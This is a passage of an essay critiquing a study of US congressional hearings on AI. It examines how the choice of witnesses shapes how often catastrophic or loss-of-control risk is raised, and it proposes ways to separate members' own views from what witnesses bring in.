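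Close reading can also miss what could be found by counting. Leach quotes Russell's estimate that AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion as an example of belief in AI's benefits. In the transcript, his next sentence begins "On the other hand" and introduces Turing's warning about machines taking control. The quotation is accurate and suits her question, but a coder looking for catastrophic risk would classify the same turn by the sentence she left out.

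Leach gives no totals for her themes, so readers can't tell how common each one was, and she reports no check by a second coder. Her figures for the witnesses are also inconsistent. She writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but her appendix lists 21 people. She classifies eight of them only as current members of the tech industry, and another five have mixed or former ties to it, so industry's share ranges from 38% to 62%, depending on the definition.

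### Who was invited

The affiliation table is still one of the most useful parts of the study, because the choice of witnesses strongly affects what a hearing covers. On the morning of the July 2023 hearing, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) described Anthropic as known for being slow and careful. Leach notes that Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter that year calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Anyone who knew these facts could have predicted that the panel would raise severe risks, whatever the senators thought.

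If the subcommittee had invited the March 2026 panel instead, most or all of the eight witness turns on catastrophic risk would probably have been absent, and Blumenthal might have said less about it too. His opening remarks on extinction drew on the witnesses' written testimony, so even a member's opening remarks can depend on who was invited. Inviting the original witnesses to the March 2026 hearing would almost certainly have added warnings of catastrophe there without changing any senator's opinion.

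The effect can also distort trends. In October 2026, Fortune (2026) ran a headline about former AI insiders who testified that it is "more likely than not" that humanity loses control. If committees invite more such witnesses after a widely reported incident, the count of invocations will rise even if legislators' views stay the same.

A chair who invites Bengio to testify has decided that his warnings deserve a public hearing. That decision is worth recording as part of the committee's agenda, but it shouldn't count as evidence of what the other members believe.

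Researchers can partly separate the two by keeping separate series for members and witnesses, and by noting whether a member raised the risk before any witness did. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi showed his clip from *The Matrix* before the witnesses spoke, while Tokuda cited Beall's testimony when she raised existential threats. Members also took the initiative at the April 2026 roundtable, which turned "toward the existential" as lawmakers aired their own anxieties, according to the news report posted by Rep. Dave Min's office. But some of those anxieties were about AI-generated pornography and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, so only remarks such as Rep. Eli Crane's question about human destruction would count as invoking catastrophic risk.

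A better test is to compare what the same legislators say in hearings with different witnesses. Blumenthal raised the risk of uncontrollable AI with Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July 2023, and again in September with Nvidia's William Dally, who had called the idea science fiction. If other members raise the risk only when a witness has just warned of it, the choice of witnesses probably explains much of what they say.
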